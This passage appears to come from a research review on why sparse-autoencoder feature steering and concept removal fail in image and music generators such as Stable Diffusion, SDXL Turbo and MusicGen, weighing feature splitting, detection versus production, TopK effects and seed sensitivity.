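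Lin and Xia trained several linked SAEs together and used a starting procedure that makes the results less sensitive to the random seed, so ordinary SAEs may vary more than theirs. They also measured only recognition, and two dictionaries that recognise chords equally well could still differ in how well they steer.

### Which causes fit the failures in images and music?

There is good evidence that object removal in Stable Diffusion can fail because an object is split across several features. SAEmnesia reduced this splitting directly by concentrating each object in one feature, which allowed much weaker suppression. But splitting can't be the whole explanation, because zeroing the cat features still left a cat in most pictures. Strong suppression also damaged the pictures, probably because it produced off-distribution activations.

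Many features in the middle block of SDXL Turbo had clear examples but hardly changed the picture, which fits the difference between detecting a concept and producing it. The AUSteer experiment on Ace-Step is even closer to the AxBench result, because the neurons that responded most consistently to piano were mostly outside the layers that controlled piano best. This is still indirect evidence about SAE features, because the Ace-Step experiment used neurons and there were few SDXL examples.

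Researchers can't apply Arad and colleagues' output score directly to these generators. A diffusion model has no vocabulary to compare with a decoder direction, and MusicGen's tokens stand for fragments of sound. The nearest equivalent is the MusicGen test by Singh and colleagues, which compared steered clips with each feature's strongest examples. They steered only at full strength, so the many failures could have come from features that only detect a concept or from features that were pushed too hard.

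Steering can also fail because the TopK rule blocks a weak edit or deletes an unrelated feature, as it did in the Multitrack Music Transformer. A direction can add the requested content but disturb its surroundings, as some of D-Scope's retrieved features did on SANA. Neither problem means the feature is a poor detector or produces the wrong concept.

Non-negative codes are a weak explanation for the failed pose changes in RIEBench, because the method used there subtracts features as well as adding them. The random seed used to train an SAE may affect steering, but this is still a conjecture for image and music models. Xu and colleagues' dictionaries gave different results, but they also differed in design and preparation. To isolate the seed's effect, researchers would need to train the same SAE from several seeds, choose features for the same concepts each time, and repeat the same edits.
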